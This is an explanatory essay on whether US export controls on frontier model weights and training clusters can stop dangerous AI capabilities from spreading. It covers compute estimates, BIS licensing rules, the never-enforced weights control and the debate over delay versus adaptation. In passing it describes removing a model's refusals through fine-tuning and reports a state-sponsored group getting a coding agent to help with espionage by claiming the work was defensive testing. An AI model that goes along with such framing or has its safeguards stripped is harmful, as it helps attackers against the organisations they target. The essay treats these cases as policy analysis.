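# Can restrictions on frontier model weights and large training clusters stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading?

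## Background: weights, training compute and export licences

Export controls on artificial intelligence require companies to get their government's permission before sending certain AI technology abroad. States have long applied such controls to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, extended them to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and wrote a rule in January 2025 that also covered some trained AI models. Its approach is based on the fact that anyone who wants their own top-end AI model must obtain either the file that contains it or enough chips to make one.

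### What weights are and what they cost

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result into a guess about the next piece of text. The model's weights are the stored numbers it uses in the multiplications. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes weights as numerical parameters that make the results of some operations count more heavily than others. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model, alter it, and train away its refusals to help with dangerous requests, and the original developer cannot switch that copy off.

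A file of model weights is easy to copy, and the copy works as well as the original. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what US export controls mean for other countries, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. At one byte per parameter, a common format, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes. They fit on one ordinary hard drive, and a fast office connection of ten gigabits a second would transfer them in about forty minutes.

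Making the numbers in the first place is another matter. Training begins with random weights. The developer's software feeds the model text, measures how far off each guess was, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better, and does this again over trillions of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). A standard rule of thumb for a model that uses all its weights on every piece of text is

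C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of weights, and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the guess, and roughly four into working out the correction.

The formula gives about 10^26 operations for a hypothetical but realistic model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, is rated at about 10^15 operations a second and achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. Training would therefore occupy about 29,000 H100s for a hundred days. Each correction to the weights depends on results from all the chips, so the developer links them with very fast networking. Chips linked closely enough to train one model together are called a training cluster.

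Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples, to give it a skill or change its behaviour. The same formula applies, but D is much smaller. With 100 million tokens, the trillion-weight model needs about 6 × 10^20 operations, which would take a single H100 under three weeks if arithmetic were the only constraint. Memory is the tighter constraint. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill thirteen of them, and adjusting every weight takes perhaps two hundred, since the software stores several working numbers for each weight. A common shortcut is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, which brings the requirement back down towards thirteen.

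Running the model (inference) takes about two operations per weight for each token, so one chip can do the arithmetic for a thousand-token answer in a few seconds. Memory again sets the minimum number of chips, and a couple of eight-chip servers are enough to run one copy. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies at once, takes a data centre. A limit on large clusters therefore severely restricts anyone who wants to train a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability of its day), but barely affects a small group that already has the weights and wants to use them.

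### Measuring a cluster

US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, so the 29,000 H100s in the example have an aggregate TPP of around 460 million. That is probably low for a frontier cluster in 2026, because the cost of training frontier models grows two to three and a half times a year, according to an estimate used by Woodward and Rogoyski. They also say that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

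In its remote-access rule of November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a threshold of 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP) for computing power that foreign data centres provide to Chinese companies and some others (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). About 760 H100 chips reach that threshold.

Regulators count operations and chips even though their concern is what a model can do. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces this practice to research on "scaling laws", which found that language models improve fairly predictably as developers add data, parameters and compute. Compute came to look like a single measure of how advanced a model was. It also suited officials, who can count chips and license shipments but cannot measure a user's intent. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set 10^26 operations as the threshold for a model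 that might threaten national security, and BIS kept training compute central to its 2025 rule.

Gupta and Reddie think this was a mistake because the order cited chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks but based its threshold on an input, which can exclude harmful systems and include harmless ones. They are right that the measure is a proxy. How much that matters depends on whether dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, which may not be equally true of cyberattacks and drone targeting systems.

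### How export licensing works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President to regulate exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090, and computers containing them as 4A090. The 2025 rule added 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the file and sell access to the model as a service.

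An export licence permits a particular transaction. The exporter tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) what the item is, who will receive it and what it will be used for, and BIS approves or refuses. The outcome depends heavily on which review policy applies. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve. A presumption of approval reverses that default, and case-by-case review has no default. BIS can change the review policy without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Those chips still needed a licence, but exporters now had a realistic chance of getting one.

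According to the law firm Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the countries facing the strictest treatment are mostly those in Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of places under a US arms embargo. Mondaq's legal summary *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) lists 23 members as of October 2023, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Haiti and Zimbabwe. Macau is not in the group, so BIS usually names it separately. The chip controls also follow ownership, so a subsidiary in Frankfurt counts as Chinese under them if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Beijing.

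A licence exception lets exporters who meet its conditions ship without applying for a licence. The Low Processing Performance exception in the 2025 rule let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, according to the text of *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies. That is about 1,700 H100s, enough for a university or a modest company.

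US export controls still apply after goods leave the country. If a company in Malaysia buys controlled servers and sells them on to a buyer in another country, the second shipment is a "re-export" and can need a US licence, as the first did. A change of user or use within Malaysia is an "in-country transfer", which can also need a licence.

If a US company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations also treat this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". US permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose. If an engineer from Shanghai opens a controlled design file in California, for example, the file has legally been exported to China. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, likewise covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could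 not quickly tell them apart from its other users, so it switched the two models off for everyone.

US export jurisdiction covers American goods and foreign goods with more than a small share of American content, generally 25 per cent. The foreign direct product rule extends it further, to some foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of American technology or production equipment, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* sets out. If a factory in Taiwan makes a chip with no American parts for a customer in Malaysia, the sale can still need a US licence because the factory relied on American design software or machines. Most of the world's advanced chips are made in Asia, so without this rule the chip controls would apply to few of them. In 2025 BIS applied the same approach to model weights trained abroad on US-controlled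 chips.

Export regulations generally do not cover published information, meaning technology or software that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further spread. This exemption protects journals, conferences and open-source software, but it has no equivalent for hardware, which cannot be published. It matters for weights because anyone can download an open-weight model. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that the 2025 rule did not control such models. A developer can therefore take its weights out of the licensing system by posting them on the internet.

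### The capabilities the controls are aimed at

BIS gave its reasons at the start of the 2025 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) draws on an assessment of February 2024 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to which AI models could

- enable advanced military and intelligence applications,
- lower the barriers for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction,
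- support powerful offensive cyber operations, and
- assist in human rights violations such as mass surveillance.

These reasons concern different actors. Mass surveillance is carried out by states and takes a great deal of computing power. The worry about weapons of mass destruction is largely about amateurs. BIS gives the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that provides a non-expert with protocols and helps when a step goes wrong. "Dangerous capability" usually means an ability that materially helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, a serious cyberattack or something comparable in war. The term covers both states and amateurs.

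The evidence on cyberattacks has grown much firmer since BIS wrote. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that, over eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. None finished the attack, and each attempt cost about £65. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published results from a simulated corporate network attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. The strongest closed-weight models completed every step in six or seven attempts out of ten, compared with one in ten for Kimi K3.

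The testers had switched off the closed-weight models' system-level safeguards, so the scores overstate what an ordinary customer could do with these models. They are closer to what someone who had stolen the weights could do. The simulated network was also weakly defended, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

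BIS had less evidence about biology. It cited the intelligence assessment and an April 2024 report from the Department of Homeland Security. The report found that advances in AI may lower the barriers to biological weapons for states and non-state groups. Both sources are judgements about what models might make possible, and they predate every model in the cyber tests above. Part of the difference is that a laboratory can build a fake company network and let a model carry out a full attack on it, whereas nobody can run the equivalent test for a pandemic.

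### The rules in order

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues its controls on advanced computing chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) records.
- 13 January 2025: the 2025 Diffusion Rule, on chips and closed model weights, takes effect, with compliance due from 15 May.
- 13 May 2025: Commerce announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which GAO finds still legally in effect a year later.
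- June 2026: Commerce directs Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.
- 19 November 2026: BIS's remote-access rule takes effect and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091.

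## The argument for control, and what "prevent" can mean

The case for controlling weights and training clusters rests on six premises:

1. Some AI models give serious help to people planning attacks.
2. The help comes with the weights, so whoever holds the file has the help.
3. Only a large training cluster can produce such weights.
4. Governments can find large clusters and decide where companies build them.
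5. Companies that keep weights or clusters abroad can protect them from thieves.
6. Nobody can reach the same capability soon by another route.

If all six claims are true, a government that licenses weights and large clusters also decides who gets the dangerous capability, for as long as the sixth claim stays true.

### What is left when a premise is false

The controls are worth their cost only if models give attackers serious help. For cyberattacks, they now appear to. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few break-ins succeeded, and the operators had to check the agent's findings because some were false. It is less clear that models give serious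 help with biological attacks. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that a biological attacker still needs materials, access to specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill.

The premise about weights also has a gap, because the group behind the espionage campaign never had them. It used the ordinary commercial product and told the model that the work was defensive testing. People can get the help with either the weights or an account, so restricting only the weights leaves access through accounts open. The developer can at least monitor accounts, and Anthropic saw what the group was doing, which it could not have done if the group had used a downloaded copy.

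The main evidence that dangerous weights need a large cluster comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute that went into a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. That is good evidence that bigger training runs give better models, but much weaker evidence that any particular ability will keep needing as much compute, since developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less. Even Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who call for a worldwide cap on training compute in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, accept that a fixed threshold goes out of date, and they would have a panel of experts keep revising it. If dangerous weights don't need a large cluster, controls on clusters still slow the arrival of the newest abilities but become less able to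 stop older ones from spreading.

Finding the clusters looks feasible. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the tools a government would need. They saw no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers or inspecting data centres, but gave their lowest grade to chips that securely report their own location. Controlling where clusters are built is harder. A satellite can photograph a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but BIS has no authority to block its construction. If a rival can fill that building with its own chips, US control over American chips and weights will not be enough to control the capability.

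Hendrycks and colleagues concede that protecting weights against a superpower is implausible. Doing so could take years and would mean removing the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies. They would settle for keeping out well-funded terrorists and stopping employees who want to leak a model on principle. Their concession covers American companies at home and leaves open how well data centres in other countries could protect weights.

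The argument for control assumes that no other route will lead to the capability soon, so its conclusion holds only for a limited time. Somebody may train the same ability more cheaply, copy it from another model's answers or publish weights that have it. Once weights are public, Barnett and colleagues write, it becomes very hard to stop people using them. If the other routes take twenty years, the controls deny the capability for most practical purposes, but if they take less than a year, the controls only delay it.

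### Denial, delay and defended delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been very little clarity or agreement about what the US export controls were for. "Prevent" can mean at least three things here:

- Permanent denial: the target never gets the capability.
- Delay: the target gets it later than it otherwise would have.
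- Defended delay: the target gets it later, and in the meantime other people do the work that makes it less harmful.

The same licensing rule could serve any of these aims, but its success would have to be judged differently for each. Permanent denial fails after a single leak, but under defended delay a leak after eighteen months may be tolerable if the likely victims have used that time well.

The lag is the time from when a capability first appears in a closed-weight frontier model to when it appears somewhere the control does not reach. Toner calls this lag an "adaptation buffer" in the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During that time, defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do, but most attackers cannot do it yet.

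Suppose that in January a company trains a closed model that can break into ordinary hospital networks, and that hospitals need twelve months to secure themselves. Write L for the lag, S for the number of months the hospitals wait before starting, and D for the time the work takes. The hospitals are then exposed for

E = S + D − L

months, or for none if the result is negative. With D at twelve months, a control that lengthens the lag from six months to twelve has these effects:

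| Lag | Hospitals start work | Attackers get the capability | Hospitals are ready | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | At once | July | January, year 2 | 6 |
| 12 months | At once | January, year 2 | January, year 2 | 0 |
| 6 months | When attackers get it | July | July, year 2 | 12 |
| 12 months | When attackers get it | January, year 2 | January, year 3 | 12 |

If the hospitals start at once, the extra six months remove the danger entirely. If they wait until attackers have the capability, S equals L, so the two cancel and the hospitals are exposed for twelve months however long the lag is. If they never start, the exposure never ends. Even in these last two cases the delay has a little value, because a harm next year is better than the same harm now and hospitals do eventually replace old computers. But nearly all of the delay's value comes from work that an export licence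 does not require anyone to do.

Toner distinguishes a policy aimed at the frontier, which moves, from one aimed at a fixed capability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack the power grid. In competition between states, delay alone can be worthwhile, because an army that is always six months behind its rival in AI remains at a disadvantage even if nobody secures a single hospital in the meantime. The fixed capability is what matters against terrorists, since a group that can make smallpox gains little from a better model and is no less dangerous because better models exist.

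### Who the controls are meant to stop

The premises matter to different degrees depending on how an opponent would get the capability.

| Opponent | How it gets the capability | What has to be true for controls to work | Realistic aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival state with its own AI companies | Trains a model on its own cluster | Training needs a large cluster; governments can keep chips from it; there is no cheaper route | Delay |
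| A state with capable spies and hackers | Steals the weights | Security holds, at home and abroad | Delay; denial only with security that nobody has yet shown |
| A small group | Downloads weights, or opens an account | The model gives serious help; nobody publishes equivalent weights | Defended delay |

China belongs in both of the first two rows. It can steal weights if it is short of chips, or build clusters if weights become harder to steal, so a control on either weights or clusters is less effective without a control on the other.

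Limits on training clusters have little direct effect on a small group, which only needs to run a model, but they do affect which models it can download. Kimi K3, for example, came from a Chinese company, so restrictions on that company's chips influence what a terrorist cell on another continent can download for free.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose different policies for these opponents. For superpowers, they propose deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage, preferably by cyberattack, any AI project that could give a rival dominance. They reserve non-proliferation for "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They also think publishing model weights could be far worse than a rival superpower stealing them, because nobody can reverse publication and terrorists are much more likely than governments to release a pathogen.

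That ranking makes sense, but it is hard to square with their enthusiasm for chip controls, because the people they most want to deny chips to are the ones who need the fewest. Toner observes that semiconductor export controls are useless against somebody with eight chips in a basement but much more realistic for limiting who can build a world-class cluster. By her account, chip controls are better suited to the contest with China than to the fight against terrorism.

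### Non-proliferation or adaptation

Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for non-proliferation on the balance between attack and defence. They argue that a dual-use technology should spread freely if it mainly helps defenders, but not if it mainly helps attackers and could cause catastrophic harm. They put biology and critical infrastructure in the dangerous class. A pathogen copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment. Power and water companies leave known software faults unfixed for years, a problem called "patch lag", because the plant cannot stop for an update, the supplier has gone out of business or other equipment works only with the old version. Defenders have to deal with every such fault because an attacker needs only one.

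From this they derive three lines of defence:

- governments track advanced chips and stop smuggling,
- developers guard their weights, and
- developers build safeguards into the models they offer to the public.

They also propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

Toner accepts that such models are dangerous and that enough people would misuse them, but she objects to trying to restrict them indefinitely. The first model with some ability may need one of the world's largest clusters, but the cost of matching it drops quickly, and often within a couple of years a high-end gaming chip can run a model that does. A government that wanted to withhold the ability indefinitely would have to monitor more people every year and would still fail. She would use the time before the ability spreads to teach infrastructure operators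 what is coming, use the best models for defensive software before attackers have equally good ones, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these ideas as sketches.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. They recommend it alongside controls, and add that controlling which systems people build and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Because expected harm also depends on adaptation, nobody can tell how dangerous a model is from the model alone. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the same release can be acceptably or unacceptably risky depending on how resilient the society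 receiving it is at the time.

Some critics think controls can make matters worse. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people who lose legal access turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and software on their own machines, where nobody supervises them. This seems right about ordinary businesses and researchers, who make up nearly all the demand, but it is less persuasive about terrorists, who were presumably avoiding supervision already.

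The best reply to the case for adaptation is that the work may not get done. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour resilience over restrictions, admit that the American government's record on resilience is underwhelming and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. Their most encouraging precedent is automated software for finding security flaws, which has outperformed people for years and has been free to everyone. Defenders gained more from it than attackers because they had better access to the systems they were testing. But most of those defenders had engineers. A rural water company has no team to run such tools, and delays in installing security patches are worst in places like that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested.

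Whether AI favours attackers is also less settled than either camp's argument needs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments for an advantage to attackers and nine for an advantage to defenders, worked through how AI might change each, and concluded that cyber conflict has too many parts for a single answer. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues more firmly that attackers gain in the short term and defenders in the long term. If that is correct, it is a strong argument for defended delay in cybersecurity, because a temporary control would cover the period when attackers have the advantage. There is no comparable forecast of when vaccines will outpace engineered viruses.

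Toner herself raises the most serious difficulty with her proposal, which is that several dangerous abilities might arrive within a few years of each other, during economic or geopolitical turmoil. She is not optimistic about the world's chances in that case. Even with one threat at a time, the lag could be too short or the necessary changes too hard. In the hospital example, the lag would be too short if D were five years and L were six months.

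The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Toner supports limited efforts to postpone the spread of a capability, and reports that many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two. The two sides still disagree about whether to plan for the controls to end. Planning for that seems wise, because if the controls fail early and nobody has done the defensive work, those who patch slowest will be exposed. If the controls last longer than expected, the work will have cost money but improved some hospitals' defenses.

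Planning for an end requires a way to tell when the defences are ready. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes to measure a society's ability to cope and adapt, but this work is still new, and no export rule discussed so far depends on such a measurement.

### Uranium and encryption

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Both are physical, few organisations can make them, and inspectors can count or weigh them. Officials measure nuclear material before and after shipment, and chip sellers could likewise report each buyer and every later move. Rivals have also cooperated on nuclear material. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its stocks through the Nunn–Lugar programme because unsecured uranium threatened everyone.

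One large difference is that every bomb needs its own uranium, while a cluster has to train a model only once, however many copies people then run. Weights are more like a bomb's design than its fuel, but stolen weights are more useful than a stolen design, which leaves the thief with nearly all the work still to do.

The quantity needed also changes. Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons required less uranium and less enrichment each year. Inspectors could manage at first by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The real nuclear regime has never faced that problem, and as Kapoor and Narayanan note, it still took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation.

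Critics of the controls tend to prefer the comparison with encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The US government long treated it as a military technology. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned an engineers' association in the 1970s that a conference talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers consulted Stanford's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. In the 1990s the government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, and protesters printed the code of a well-known algorithm on T-shirts.

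For most of that decade, companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a computer trying a million a second can test them all in under thirteen days. The rule probably gave eavesdroppers some years in which much of the world's commercial software was easy to break, but it also left honest users with weak protection. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) examines the rule's effect on privacy technology inside the United States, where the controls were not supposed to apply. On 14 January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, issued new rules that the computer industry regarded as a victory. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 did not reverse the change (Diffie and Landau, *September 11th Did Not Change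 Cryptography Policy*).

The history of encryption controls is discouraging for published weights, which are also software and largely outside export law. It is a poorer guide to weights that a company keeps secret. A competent programmer could read a paper on encryption and write a working version at home, but a paper on a frontier model is little use without a large computing cluster. Cryptographers also wanted to publish, while the companies with the most capable closed models have strong commercial reasons not to. The consequences of failure differ too, because strong encryption mainly protects people. The collapse of its controls made banking and shopping safer, but the collapse of controls on a tool for attacking hospitals would bring no such benefit.

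Chips have a better precedent in CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted high-technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that, for practical purposes, it worked. CoCom had an easier job than anyone trying to keep a fixed capability from terrorists. It mostly restricted machines, its members included the main suppliers, and it could succeed by keeping one rival superpower behind in a long-term competition.

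## Licensing the export of weights and access to them

The United States has tried to control both the weights of advanced models and the use of models whose weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS introduced its control on weights, ECCN 4E091, in the 2025 Diffusion Rule but never enforced it. In June 2026, the government imposed the control on use in an unpublished letter to one company, which shut down two models worldwide within hours.

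### What ECCN 4E091 covered

ECCN 4E091 applied to the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The count included later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and selecting the training data. The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a reasonable proxy for performance and promised to consider better measures if any appeared. It saw no benefit in a lower threshold, because models below 10^26 operations were already stored all over the world and foreign companies also offered them. Government experts expected the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

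No model on the market had reached the threshold yet. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the threshold as roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time. A legal summary on Mondaq reports that BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria.

Published weights were exempt at any size. BIS also exempted closed models that offered nothing beyond what anyone could already download. Call T the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model. A closed model with training compute C needed a licence only if

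C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ T.

The AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to judge which open model was best, using a combination of common benchmarks. Exporters could then classify their own models or ask BIS to do it. BIS described this as an exemption for "less powerful" models, but the test counted training operations. A company with unusually efficient training methods could have used fewer than T operations to build a closed model stronger than any open one, and exported it freely. BIS knew that such methods existed, because it said closed developers had made private advances that got more capability out of the same compute.

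A company could also take an open model, train it further and keep the result secret. The result stayed exempt if the extra training was below a limit, but accounts of that limit differ. BIS's introduction to the rule put it at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of T, whichever was higher. The summary on Mondaq gives 10^25 or 10 per cent, and Perkins Coie gives 2.5 × 10^25 or 25 per cent. The difference would have mattered only to a company planning a very large training run. Ordinary fine-tuning of a trillion-weight model takes around 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the smallest of these limits, so fine-tuning an open model to remove its refusals would have stayed far below all of them.

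The rule also covered weights trained outside the United States. BIS treated a data centre as a factory and the weights as its product, so if the data centre's main equipment was under US export control, the weights were too. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a closed model on Nvidia chips, using 3 × 10^26 operations, would have needed US permission to send the weights to a customer in India. It would still have needed permission after training the model further on other chips or quantizing it, which shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, but not after publishing the weights.

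BIS also worried that a US cloud company might train a model for a foreign firm's US subsidiary and hand over the weights inside the United States. The subsidiary could then send them to its parent. BIS told cloud companies to treat such orders as a warning sign and ask whether the customer meant to export the model.

### Who could have received the weights

BIS would have started from a presumption of denial for most of the world. It thought even one leak could do extreme harm, since a terrorist group that got the weights might have the model's full abilities permanently. It also thought leaks were likely, because anyone can copy and send weights with ordinary computers. Applications for the United States' listed allies would have started from a presumption of approval.

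Most exports to those allies would not have needed a licence application. The rule listed eighteen places besides the United States, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, Canada and ten members of the European Union. A licence exception let companies headquartered in the United States or any of these places receive controlled weights, and store them anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if they met conditions on storage security. The exception depended more on where a company was headquartered than on where it kept the weights, so a US cloud company could have stored them in its own data centre in Brazil, while a Brazilian company doing the same would have needed a licence that BIS normally refused.

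The rule also required no licence for deemed exports of 4E091 weights (releases to foreign nationals inside the United States) when the recipient worked for a company based in the United States or a listed ally. A Chinese citizen employed by a Californian laboratory could therefore have kept working with the weights.

### Three invented models

Suppose the best open-weight model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and anyone else would need the same number to match it, so T is 8 × 10^25. Three companies want to send the weights of their closed models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, to a customer in Brazil. Alder and Birch are new models. Cedar's developer started from the best open-weight model and added 3 × 10^25 operations of training.

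| Model | Total operations | Status when T is 8 × 10^25 | Status when T is 4 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 × 10^26 | Controlled | Free |
| Birch | 6 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |
| Cedar | 1.1 × 10^26 | Controlled | Free |

All three initially need a licence. Alder and Birch exceed both 10^26 and T. Cedar's total is just over 10^26, and its extra training exceeds the allowance for modified open models. By BIS's figures, that allowance is 2 × 10^25, a quarter of T. Cedar would also exceed the allowance under either law firm's figures.

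Then another company publishes a better model that would take 4 × 10^26 operations to match, which raises T to that number. Alder and Cedar are now below T, so their developers can send the files to Brazil without asking anyone, even though neither model has changed. Birch stays controlled until somebody publishes a model that takes more than 6 × 10^26 operations to match. The fine-tuning allowance, which is a quarter of T, grows from 2 × 10^25 to 10^26.

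### Why BIS let the control weaken

ECCN 4E091 could therefore cover only closed models that were better than the best open ones. BIS designed it that way because a spy or terrorist has no reason to steal a closed model when a better one is free to download. The exemption also spared American companies from needing a licence to sell what their foreign competitors were giving away.

BIS did not control open models too because it judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. Small research groups used them to study safety and build defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had built some of the best translation software on them. BIS also judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It said the government would keep watching and might act if the risks grew.

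This was a policy of delay, and BIS more or less said so. It claimed that the policy would, among other benefits, allow time to understand each generation of models and develop safety measures before the weights spread around the world. This reasoning is close to the idea of defended delay.

The delay would probably have been short. The National Law Review reports that in May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, placed the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it reports, CAISI judged another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If the exemption had followed those findings, a closed model's weights would have needed a licence for six months to a year. The companies publishing the strongest open models by then were Chinese,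 so a release by one of them could have ended a US licence requirement.

BIS's argument about incentives is sound if the open model is as good as the closed one at the dangerous task. Common benchmarks may not show whether it is. Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. But Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test of whether models could write working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so for about twenty of the flaws. One benchmark is thin evidence, but it shows how a closed model could have stopped being covered by the export control while still being much more useful to an attacker than any open model.

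### Never enforced, then removed

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that the department told companies the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Most of the public argument over the rule was about chips.

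The press release did not amend the rule, and BIS published no amendment in the Federal Register, so ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations but was not enforced. In May 2026 GAO concluded that the announcement was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. In July BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register that it was not enforcing the chip controls, but it did not mention weights there. The National Law Review warned that summer that Commerce could start enforcing the control on weights again without notice.

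That uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when the new rule on remote access to chips removed ECCN 4E091 and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control on weights trained abroad applied only to items in ECCN 4E091, so it now covers nothing. BIS kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

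A US company can now send a closed frontier model to an ordinary customer in Brazil without a licence under any control written specifically for weights. It has strong commercial reasons not to, and Commerce still has several ways to intervene:

- **Conditions on chips.** Under the chip rule of January 2026, cloud companies that receive certain chips in China must promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. The November rule also requires a licence when remote computing power goes into training or supplying models for companies from China and other restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
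- **A temporary listing.** BIS has a holding category, 0Y521, for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, suggest that BIS could use it to tell all developers which technical features concern the government.
- **A letter to one company.** BIS can inform a company privately that particular transactions need a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter.

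The letter is the fastest of these. In April 2025 Commerce used one to stop Nvidia selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and the only public record of the letter was the company's filing to investors.

### The June 2026 directive

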